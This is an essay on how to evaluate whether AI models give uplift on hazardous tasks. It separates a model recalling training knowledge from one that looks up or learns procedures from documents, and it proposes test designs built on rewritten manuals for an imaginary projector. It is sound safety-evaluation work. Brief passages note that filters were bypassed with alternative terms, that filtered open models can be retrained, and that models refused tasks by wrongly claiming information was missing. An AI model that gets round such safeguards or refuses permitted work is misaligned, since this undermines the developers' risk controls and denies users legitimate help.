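Suppose two models each raise the number of clocks novices can repair from 10 to 30 out of 50. One model learned clock repair in training but is bad at following unfamiliar instructions. The other learned almost nothing about clocks in training but learns well from the manuals its users find online. A trial would give both models the same result. Now suppose a clockmaker gives the novices an unpublished manual for a new kind of mechanism. The first model might do little more than quote from it, while the second might help them repair the clock.

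The new manual would also help people who have no model. If it were clear enough for them to repair the new clocks on their own, a model would add little uplift. If it were long and obscure, a model that learned from it well might help a lot. The long-form virology tasks may be an example of the first case, since people with only the internet and the paper scored higher on them than on any of the other three tests in the table. A trial in which participants use only public documents can't show which case would apply to a document they have never seen.

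## What does each mechanism imply for uplift risk?

When someone already has a set of documents, uplift is their chance of success with the documents and the model, minus their chance with the documents alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word "uplift" makes people expect an improvement and recommends naming the system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead. The warning is fair, because a model can lower performance by misleading someone who would have understood the documents without it.

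Suppose the task is to weave a pattern on an imaginary loom. Someone has to work out the procedure from a text, and then the person has to carry it out by hand. Let *a* be the chance that the person works out the procedure alone, *m* the chance that the model works it out when the person can't, and *h* the chance that the person can carry it out once they know it. If the model never misleads anyone,

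uplift = (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*)*h* − *ah* = (1 − *a*)*mh*

One text is a beginner's guide and the other is an engineer's notes. A novice has a 90% chance of understanding the guide and a 10% chance of understanding the notes, while a specialist has a 90% chance of understanding the notes. A strong model has an 80% chance of working out the procedure from either text, and a weak model that mostly quotes has a 10% chance. The novice has a 50% chance of doing the manual work correctly, and the specialist has a 90% chance.

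| Text | Person | Model | Success with text alone | Success with text and model | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's guide | Novice | Strong | 45% | 49% | 4 |
| Engineer's notes | Novice | Strong | 5% | 41% | 36 |
| Engineer's notes | Novice | Weak | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Engineer's notes | Specialist | Strong | 81% | 88.2% | 7.2 |

Uplift is greatest where the model can use a document that the person cannot. The novice is more likely to succeed with the beginner's guide than with the notes, but most of that chance comes from the guide rather than the model.

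*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with harmless texts. In the experiment, 4,563 people with no background in the subject they read about were given either difficult texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Simplification raised accuracy on comprehension questions from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points on biomedical papers. Accuracy tended to rise most on questions that few people had answered correctly from the original. Some of that trend may be noise, since a question with low accuracy by chance in one group would tend to have higher accuracy in the other, but the gain on biomedical papers is too large to dismiss as noise. The experiment measured understanding of short passages, not whether anyone could follow a procedure.

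### Does the mechanism matter if the outcome is the same?

Uplift is the difference between how well people perform a task with the model and without it. A randomised trial can measure that difference without any theory of what happens inside the model, so one could argue that the mechanism is irrelevant. A theory could even do harm if a developer used it to dismiss a large measured effect as "only lookup".

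This holds for a risk that a trial has already measured, and a developer who finds large uplift should respond to it whatever the cause. But a trial covers particular people, documents and models, and the developer also has to predict what will happen with other documents and choose a safeguard that will work. In the clock-repair example, where two models gave equal uplift, removing texts about clocks from the training data would eliminate most of the uplift from the model that recalls, but perhaps little from the model that learns from manuals.

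Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also argue for studying mechanisms, meaning how people and models work together. In their pilot study, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are far too few to estimate an effect, but the researchers also learned from watching how people used the models. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, a safeguard they would not have thought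 of from success rates alone.

The table shows how the prospects for different safeguards depend on what the model does with a document.

| | The document cues stored knowledge | The model looks up a statement | The model learns a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the risk | What the model learned in training | What the document states | What the document explains and how well the model learns from it |
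| Data filtering | Helps if it is thorough | Hardly helps | Helps if it removes background that the document leaves out |
| Restricting documents | Hardly helps | Helps | Helps until another source explains the procedure |
| Screening prompts | Helps if the screen catches the request | Helps, because the hazardous text is in the prompt | Helps less if the material is unfamiliar |
| How new literature affects a test of the model | Hardly at all | It adds statements the model can find | It can add procedures the model can learn |

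### When the document only cues stored knowledge

A user doesn't need a particular document to elicit what a model learned in training. A different text or a well-phrased question might work as well, so restricting documents achieves little. The text that elicits the knowledge may also be harmless, so a screen has to check the user's request and preferably the model's answer.

Filtering is most useful here because it prevents the model from acquiring the knowledge. A determined user could try to put the knowledge back into a downloadable model through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, though the researchers concede that it isn't much training in absolute terms. They think collecting good data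 may be the greater obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

A test of stored knowledge should stay valid until the developer updates the model, if the testers tried enough different prompts to find the right cue.

An uplift figure can go out of date sooner, because new literature also helps people who have no model. If the novice had only the engineer's notes and someone then published the beginner's guide, the novice's chance of success without the strong model would rise from 5% to 45%. The model's uplift would fall from 36 points to 4, though the model had not changed.

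### When the model looks up what the document states

A model that only finds statements in a document can't give a user any information that the document doesn't already contain. It mainly makes the search faster, which could still matter to someone with thousands of pages and little time. Bengio and colleagues report that novices can find relevant information and put it in context faster with models than with internet searches.

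Filtering hardly helps when a model is given the relevant documents, since the filtered models could answer questions from abstracts. Controlling which documents the model can read is more promising. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous material out of a model's weights and store it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. The company could also screen documents that users paste in. Neither measure would stop someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer and already has the documents.

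New papers contain new statements for the model to find, so a list of what it can answer soon becomes incomplete. The effect on uplift is easier to predict, because anyone who has the paper can usually find the same statement without the model.

### Do public documents add any risk?

A model seems to add little by repeating a public document. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a strong version of this objection, arguing that assessors should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing technology already allows. On this view, a model that supplies biological information available on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. The paper cites two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to relevant information compared with the internet, and it adds that information may not be the main obstacle. More recent evidence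 gives the objection some support. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key paper for a task, access to models produced no measurable uplift, and the scores of people with models fell slightly as they worked.

The objection is largely right about lookup. But someone can have a document without understanding it, like the novice with the engineer's notes. The biomedical papers in the reading experiment were public too, and readers still understood them better with a model's help.

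People also have to choose which documents to trust. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50. The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for just four of the 193. A novice who picks a paper from such a literature could easily choose one that even professionals can't reproduce. A model that has compared many papers might choose better, though models in the laboratory trial often recommended the wrong materials.

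Models may also help people troubleshoot. Papers usually describe the attempt that worked, but a person whose own attempt has failed needs a diagnosis that fits their case. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists troubleshooting among the ways models lower barriers for inexperienced people, along with searching the literature and reasoning through protocols. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about combining information from different sources and tailoring advice. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the laboratory trial suggests that the benefit in 2025 was modest at best. But they explain how a model could add risk using only public documents.

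The size of the added risk also depends on what counts as already available. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success without any model, and each of six successive releases adds 5 points. If testers compare each new model only with the previous one, they will find 5 points of uplift every time, although the chance of success has risen to 35%. The previous edition of Bengio's report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, describes how this can happen by accident: search engines now include AI features, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be getting help from a model. To measure the total effect of AI, testers need a baseline from before AI was available, as Anthropic did when it limited a control group to 2023-level online resources.

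### When the model learns a procedure from the document

If a model can learn from what it reads, the risk depends on the documents its users have as well as on its training. Filtering the training data still makes a difference if a document is clear only to someone with the right background. One passage in the reading experiment mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". Gemini's version explained that emphysema is a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs. The original didn't contain that explanation, so it presumably came from the model's weights. Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on such stored knowledge and may struggle with new terms.

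A model trained without any lung medicine might therefore fail to explain the passage unless the user also supplied a textbook. Filtering would then make the task harder rather than impossible, because the user would have to find the missing background and the model would have to learn it from a longer prompt. Longer prompts made all the models tested on CL-bench less accurate.

Restricting one document helps only if no other available text explains the same procedure. Screening is also harder than it is with lookup, because a newly invented procedure may not resemble anything on a list of known hazards. The screening system may have to understand the document to recognise the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed existing filters by using alternative terms.

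A reassuring test result can become outdated fastest when a model relies on in-context learning. A model that fails with the engineer's notes may succeed as soon as someone publishes a clearer version, or once it can test its own work, as happened with the unfamiliar programming languages. Further training in using documents can also make the result outdated, even if closed-book scores stay the same.

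### New procedures made from familiar steps

Most real cases probably involve both recall and learning. Technical papers tend to name standard techniques without explaining them, and describe in detail only what is changed. The model then has to recall the standard steps from training and learn from the document how to combine them. No study shows how common this is, but the strongest models did something similar when they wrote programs in unfamiliar languages by way of Python.

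Suppose a new weaving pattern combines ten standard steps in an unusual order. The document gives the order, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each step right from its training. If errors are independent, it will get the whole procedure right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose the developer had filtered texts about one of the steps out of the training data, reducing the model's chance of getting that step right to 20%. Its chance of getting the whole procedure right falls to about 13%.

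A filter that removes one necessary step can therefore provide substantial protection, even if the model knows the rest. It works best on rare steps with few ordinary uses. Developers can't remove common steps without making the model worse for everyone, as general coding ability showed. A user could restore the missing step with another document but would first have to notice what was missing, which could be difficult for a novice if the model confidently gives a wrong answer.

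In such cases, filtering and screening can reinforce each other. Screening matters most for the document that explains the rare step, since the other steps may look innocent. But if a model has already learned all the steps, filtering can't withhold any of them, and a single new paper describing the right order could make the procedure available.

### What documents leave out

Even a perfect explanation helps little if the novice can't carry it out. If the novice's practical skill were good enough only 10% of the time instead of 50%, the strong model's uplift with the engineer's notes would fall from 36 points to 7.2. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. The essay *Tacit Knowledge* argues that published protocols have existed for decades and that finding instructions is not the hard part of making a biological weapon.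 *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* likewise argues that assessments give too much weight to written knowledge and too little to practical skill and the difficulty of making all the stages work together.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. They warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, and argue that models can put into words much of what a technical project requires. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that such a person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed.

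The laboratory trial provides evidence for both sides. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. However, almost no one completed all the central tasks, even with an equipped laboratory and materials provided. The protection that hands-on skill requirements provide therefore seems to vary greatly between tasks, so assessors shouldn't assume the same value of *h* for all of them.

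A model may also know practical details that a document leaves out. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, without any documents, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Filtering might therefore reduce uplift even when the user has a complete manual, because the model would be less able to help when the instructions didn't work. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test could not have detected this benefit, since the abstract always contained the answer.

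## How should an evaluation tell the two apart?

An open-book score combines what a model remembered, what it copied and what it learned. To separate them, a tester can ask the same questions several times and change only the document in the prompt. The label and cipher experiments used this method with short texts, and it also works for manuals.

Take the Corvane 16, an imaginary film projector whose sixty-page service manual has been online for years, so a model may have read it in training. The manual explains how to adjust and repair the projector, and it includes worked cases and a service log. A tester could proceed as follows:

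1. Write questions whose answers a careful reader could work out from the manual.
2. Make another version of the manual with different names, values and rules, and work out the new answers.
3. Ask the original questions under four conditions: with no document, with the manual for a different projector, with the real manual, and with the real manual minus either its examples or its explanations.
4. Ask the rewritten questions with the rewritten manual, and again with no document.
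5. Repeat each prompt several times, and mark the rewritten questions against the new answers.

| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Different projector's manual and no document | Whether general text about projectors helps the model recall what it knows, or distracts it |
| Real manual and different projector's manual | What this particular manual adds, through lookup, learning or a more specific cue |
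| Rewritten manual and rewritten questions alone | What the model took from the document and could not have remembered |
| Real manual and rewritten manual | How much stored knowledge of the Corvane helped, plus any confusion from the changes |
| Whole manual and each shortened version | How much the model relied on the examples or on the explanations |

The manual for the different projector should be about as long as the real one, because length alone can lower a score. For the same reason, the tester should replace the text cut from the shortened versions with irrelevant text.

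### Rewriting the document

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, show how to rewrite documents consistently. They produced two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto had to become the University of Metrovale. They gave six models 1,200 questions that each required facts from several documents. With no documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version and close to zero on the invented one. With the right documents in the prompt, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one.

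The models did worse on the invented version when they had to search for the documents, largely because the search system found fewer of the right ones. A tester who wants to measure learning should therefore put the documents in the prompt, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for a failure to learn.

Gu and colleagues changed only names and dates, deliberately leaving general knowledge useful. For a manual, the tester also has to change some of the rules, because a model that already knows how to repair the Corvane could recall the usual steps and attach the new names to them. To keep the new manual consistent, the tester must then recalculate every worked case that depends on a changed value.

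### Checking that the questions need the document

The AllSpark Team compared scores with and without a document when it made the training data for *Learning to Learn from Context*. A large model answered each question twice, once with a rewritten document and once from memory. Another model marked both answers against a list of criteria. If *p*₊ is the share of criteria met with the document and *p*₋ the share met without it, the team kept a question only when

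*p*₊ ≥ 60%, *p*₋ ≤ 30% and *p*₊ − *p*₋ ≥ 40 percentage points

The team calls this a gap check. The first condition removes questions that the model can't answer even with the document, and the second removes those it can answer from memory. The third requires the document to make a large difference. A question with pass rates of 65% with the document and 28% without it would meet the first two conditions but fail the third. The team didn't require *p*₋ to be zero, because a model can meet some criteria, such as those about format, without the document. At first, 32.5% of the questions failed the check. A model then used the reason for each rejection to write a replacement, and the team discarded any replacements that failed too.

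The team also audited the rewriting by testing a model with no document in its prompt. The model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly, but it scored nearly zero after the team rewrote the standard, because what it remembered conflicted with the new version. The audit shows that rewriting can make a model's memory useless, but not that the model could learn the new standard, since it was never given the document.

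A model's written reasoning can also be evidence. In an AllSpark Team example, a model gave the publication details of a real standard from memory and checked the title page only after drafting its answer. Gu and colleagues counted such cases in a task where models moved between pages by following links. Even when GPT-5-mini could read the pages in full, 35% of its steps mentioned a real person, place or other named thing that had not appeared on any page it had visited. Such a count is a minimum, since a model can use its memory without writing it down.

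The gap check was designed to select training data, and it has weaknesses as an evaluation tool. It lets lookup questions through, because a model also needs the document to copy an answer from it. It would also bias the results if the tester used the same model to choose the questions and to take the test, because every remaining question would be one that the model had already answered fairly well with the document and badly without it.

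*RECON* (2026) tests reasoning over long case files. Its filter had three models attempt 1,604 questions closed-book, meaning without the files, and flagged any question that at least two of them answered correctly. The paper warns that those models' closed-book scores on the final 1,414 questions are artificially low. Testers should therefore use other models to choose the questions, and report the tested model's closed-book score on all the questions.

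*RECON* also told its models not to answer unless they were confident, whereas the AllSpark Team told its model to answer as best it could. The AllSpark instruction is better for assessing risk, because a model may be able to answer correctly even when it is not confident.

### Grading the questions by what they demand

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) takes from open-book exams the lesson that a good question requires students to apply the book rather than find something in it. The paper also describes how a US national assessment sorts mathematics questions by how they relate to a calculator. Testers can similarly sort questions by what a model must do with the document.

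Suppose the Corvane manual specifies a pressure of 120 grams for the spring that holds the film flat. It subtracts 5 grams for every ten years of the film's age beyond 20. A separate page adds 8 grams if the film has tape joins. The service log lists lamp settings of 4, 5 and 7 for speeds of 16, 18 and 22 frames per second, but the manual gives no rule relating lamp setting to speed.

| Demand | Question | Answer |
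|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What is the pressure for new film? | 120 grams |
| Application | What is the pressure for 50-year-old film? | 105 grams |
| Combination | What if the 50-year-old film has tape joins? | 113 grams |
| Induction | What is the lamp setting at 24 frames per second? | 8 |

The grade depends on the document as well as the question. If a worked case in the manual involves a 50-year-old film, the application question becomes a lookup question. The tester should therefore search the manual for every answer and change any question whose answer appears there, unless the question is meant to test lookup. For induction questions, the examples must also rule out other plausible rules.

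These questions have short answers, which are easy to mark, but a real repair involves many steps. Some tasks should therefore ask for a complete plan, such as one for preparing a damaged film and the projector for a screening. The tester can then mark each step and the plan as a whole.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions of each grade. In the rewritten manual, the tester has renamed the projector, set the basic pressure to 90 grams, and changed the other rules, so a 50-year-old film now needs 78 grams. The table shows how many questions an imaginary model answers correctly.

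| Prompt | Lookup | Application | Combination | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 22 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Different projector's manual | 24 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Real manual | 97 | 81 | 58 | 31 |
| Real manual without examples or log | 95 | 74 | 39 | 8 |
| Real manual without explanations | 41 | 52 | 30 | 30 |
| Rewritten questions, no document | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewritten manual | 94 | 70 | 41 | 29 |

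The model can answer 20 application questions with no document, so it already has some information about the Corvane. The manual for the other projector raises the score to 27, although it contains none of the Corvane's settings. That manual may have helped the model retrieve those settings from its training, in which case the no-document test alone understates how much information the model already has.

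With the real manual, the score rises to 81, but the names of the Corvane's parts might have helped the model recall more stored knowledge, so the rise is not clear evidence of learning. The rewritten manual gives better evidence. The model answers 70 of the application questions on that manual correctly, compared with one when it has no document. It could not have remembered or copied those answers, so it must have learned how to apply the new rules.

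The model is less reliable when it has to combine rules or infer one. Even 70% accuracy is low for a long procedure. If a repair required ten independent steps of that difficulty, the model would get all of them right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). It might do much better if it could test each step and correct its mistakes, so the tester should also try the complete task with whatever feedback a real user would have.

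Removing the explanations lowers the application score by 29 questions, while removing the examples lowers it by 7. This model therefore relies mostly on the explanations, unlike Gemini with the Kalamang grammar book. But a shortened manual may lack the information needed to answer some questions. For example, the induction score falls to 8 without the service log because the log was the only source of the pattern. The tester should compare scores only on questions that a person could still answer from the shortened manual.

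### Why the rewritten score is a cautious estimate

Suppose that 12 of the 30 wrong application answers with the rewritten manual would have been right for the original. For example, the model gives 105 grams for the 50-year-old film instead of 78, because it uses the old rule even though the new one is in its prompt. With the original manual, the same reliance on memory would have produced a correct answer. The score of 81 with the original manual may therefore overstate how much the model learned, and the score of 70 with the rewritten one may understate it.

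If a manual were completely new, the model would have no old values to recall, and it might get some of those 12 questions right. A reasonable estimate of its ability to apply new rules would therefore be between 70% and 82%. The tester can get this range with little extra work by marking the rewritten answers against both sets of correct answers.

Experiments suggest that the size of the conflict depends on how the tester rewrites the document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced different proportions of the names in documents with invented ones and tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell as the proportion of replaced names rose to 50%, then partly recovered as it rose to 100%. Mixing familiar names with false statements about them seems to reduce accuracy more than inventing the whole document does. Even with every name replaced, accuracy was lower than with the real documents.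 Gu and colleagues, however, found no such loss when the documents were in the prompt. The tester should therefore replace every name, but can't assume that this removes the conflict.

The prompt also affects whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which seven models ignored a contradictory document about 47% of the time. In a later experiment, models followed such a document when it was the only one in the prompt but resisted it if they had first been shown text that supported what they had learned in training. The tester should give the model only the rewritten manual and tell it to follow the manual even where it differs from what the model learned in training.

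A high score on the rewritten document is strong evidence that the model can learn, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. A model that fails with a rewritten document might succeed with a new one that contradicts nothing it knows, so a risk assessor who relies on the estimate could underestimate the danger.

### Comparing models trained with and without the subject

Researchers can change what the model learned in training instead of changing the document. Using a pair such as the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues avoids conflict between the document and the model's stored knowledge. If the model trained without texts about projectors does as well with the real manual as the unfiltered model, it didn't need stored knowledge of projectors. If it does equally well on lookup but worse on combination, the manual probably left out background knowledge that the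 unfiltered model had.

Apart from the filtering, the two models have to be alike. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the filtered models' training text so that every model trained on the same total amount. They also replaced some of the removed documents with harmless scientific ones, because a filtered model might otherwise do worse simply from training on less science.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but training a second frontier model would be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers can run application and combination tests on them. These tests would show how filtering and context learning interact in small models, though a large model might fill more of the gaps that filtering leaves.

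### Varying how much the model reads

A score for the whole manual doesn't show how much of it the model needed. The tester can start with the title page, then add the relevant rule, the rest of the chapter and finally the complete manual. If accuracy rises sharply with the title page alone, the model is recalling what it learned in training, because a title page contains no rules. If accuracy rises only when the tester adds the relevant rule, the model is probably using the document.

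The tester can also vary the number of worked cases. GPT-4 took between four and eight demonstrations to switch from ordinary addition to Lin and Lee's altered version. A similar test with the rewritten manual would show how many cases the model needs before it stops using the Corvane's old settings.

If a model does well with the relevant page but badly with all sixty, it can use the rule but has trouble finding it. This is not very reassuring, because a user could divide the manual into sections or ask the model to make notes first. The tester should therefore report both scores.

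### Giving people the same documents

Measuring uplift requires human volunteers, and none of these comparisons includes them. All the volunteers should receive the same manual, and a randomly chosen half should also have the model. If they use the rewritten manual, neither the model's memory nor an internet search can supply the answers, so any uplift must come from the model's use of the manual. The tester can repeat the experiment with the real manual and new volunteers to see how much larger the uplift is when the model's memory can also help.

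This works for written plans or a simulated projector, but not for hands-on repairs, because a real Corvane wouldn't run on the altered settings. For those, the tester would need a real device too new or obscure for the model to know.

Human trials also need many participants. If 30% of people succeed with the manual alone and 50% succeed with both the manual and the model, a trial needs about 93 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 435 per group. This is one reason the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive. Their trial also set an easier intermediate goal for each task in advance, which is worth copying because it gives some information even when few people finish.

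Researchers must also decide before a trial begins how to treat people who leave or break the rules. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures in their main analysis. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### Errors that distort the scores

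Refusals distort a comparison most when their rate differs between conditions. A hazardous document in the prompt, for example, could trigger refusals that the question alone does not, making the model appear less capable with the document. But some apparent refusals do reflect inability. Dou and colleagues found that when models refused CL-bench tasks, the stated reason was typically a lack of information, although the context contained everything they needed. The tester should count refusals separately, read them to find the reason, and, where possible, also use a version of the model without safety training.

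Multiple-choice tests allow shortcuts. On one widely used biology test, always picking the longest answer scores far above chance. Written answers avoid this problem and also suit questions about procedures better. If testers have to use multiple choice, they should also give the model the options without the question, to measure how well it scores from the options alone.

A low score may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. Peh and colleagues argue that when a test allows people to use AI, testers should measure what the AI can do without human skill by simulating the strongest effortless strategy, not just the most obvious one. Similarly, a tester should measure a model's stored knowledge with its best closed-book prompt, and spend as much effort on finding that prompt as on finding a good open-book one. If the tester improves only the open-book prompt, the document will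 seem more useful than it is. Testers should choose prompts on separate practice questions, because the prompt that scores best on the real test may have done so partly by luck.

A model may score poorly because it had too little time to reason. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that letting models use more tokens substantially improved their results on several tests, including difficult mathematics and cybersecurity. It warns that tests with a fixed token limit may increasingly underestimate new models, and recommends reporting scores for a range of limits. On CL-bench, more reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered its score in some categories.

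A model that runs out of tokens doesn't always do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, but a much larger limit barely improved its success rate. To find out whether the limit is holding a model back, the tester has to raise it and see whether the score changes.

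A test with too few questions or runs gives imprecise results. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Comparing two conditions question by question is more precise. If 15 questions went from right to wrong when the tester switched to the rewritten manual, and 4 went from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Even 400 questions about one projector mainly show how the model handles one manual, so the tester needs several manuals to draw a more general conclusion.

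Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model fails a task in all of *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Peh and colleagues work out what this means in practice:

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

It takes 29 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 10%. A user who can try many times and recognise a good answer may not need a high success rate.

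A proxy task may be unsuitable. A model that learns to repair an imaginary projector may not be able to learn a hazardous procedure, and vice versa. In Hong and colleagues' trial, strong results on biology tests did not lead to a clear advantage in the laboratory. Peh and colleagues note that even among people, performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another.

A proxy should therefore resemble the real task in the features that make it difficult, such as the number of steps, how much the document leaves out, how soon a mistake becomes visible and whether a single error ruins the result. The tester can partly check this without hazardous material by testing models on several harmless procedures, such as repairing a projector, dyeing cloth and tuning an instrument. If models that do well on one procedure often do badly on the others, the tester has little reason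 to expect any of these procedures to predict performance on a hazardous task.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already covers much of what readers need. Its 28 criteria include the number and type of questions, how graders marked the answers, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, how testers prompted it, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. They also include results under alternative conditions, but none is specifically about documents in the prompt. A report on learning from documents should add:

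- the length and type of each document, and whether the model could have seen it in training;
- the scores under all the conditions, separately for lookup, application, combination and induction;
- how the testers rewrote the documents, and how many wrong answers matched the original version;
- the number of refusals under each condition;
- the score at each reasoning limit, and whether the model could use tools or test its answers.

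*STREAM* also asks developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a worrying capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. For the Corvane, the tester might decide that a score above 50% on combination questions with the rewritten manual would show substantial ability to learn procedures. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain away an inconvenient result.

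Some of these details could help someone misuse a model. *STREAM* recommends that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Outsiders can use *STREAM* as a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did for three model reports from spring 2025.

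### What is affordable before a release

The five-condition test needs no human participants and no additional training. For the Corvane, 400 questions, five prompts that include a manual, and five runs of each would require 10,000 long answers. If the manual has 30,000 tokens, the model would read about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their small models on 550 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

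Writing the questions could take longer than running them, since each CL-bench context took 20 hours of specialist work. Models can do much of this work, as they did for the AllSpark Team, but specialists should check at least a sample of the resulting questions before anyone bases a safety decision on them. Developers can prepare the material before a new model is ready and change the names and values for each release. According to Peh and colleagues, changes that make no difference to people can still make a task easier or harder for a model, so each new version of the material needs its own closed-book check.

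| Design | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Five conditions with graded questions | Writing and checking questions | Before every major release |
| Different amounts of context and reasoning | More runs | Before every major release |
| People working on written tasks | Recruitment and weeks of work | When the model's own scores rise substantially |
| Filtered and unfiltered twins | Training more models | As separate research on smaller models |
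| Hands-on trial | A laboratory and months of work | At intervals, not for every release |

Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their eight-week trial ended. Few developers would delay a release that long, so they will usually have to rely on tests of the model alone, checked against occasional human trials. If a developer can add only one test to its present ones, it should add the rewritten document with application and combination questions, because a high score there can't come from recalling the original or from copying. The developer should repeat the test after any further training.
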